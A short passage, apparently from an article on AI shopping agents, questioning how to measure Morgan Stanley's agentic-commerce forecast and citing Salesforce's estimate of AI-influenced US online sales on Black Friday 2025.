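Morgan Stanley's forecast is also hard to check without knowing how much of a purchase an agent must handle for the purchase to count. Agents have barely started placing orders themselves, but if advice is enough, the forecast may have come true before Muse existed. Salesforce's estimate of AI-influenced sales in the United States on Black Friday 2025 was about a quarter of the $11.8 billion that shoppers spent online that day, though the two figures come from different companies and may not cover the same shops.
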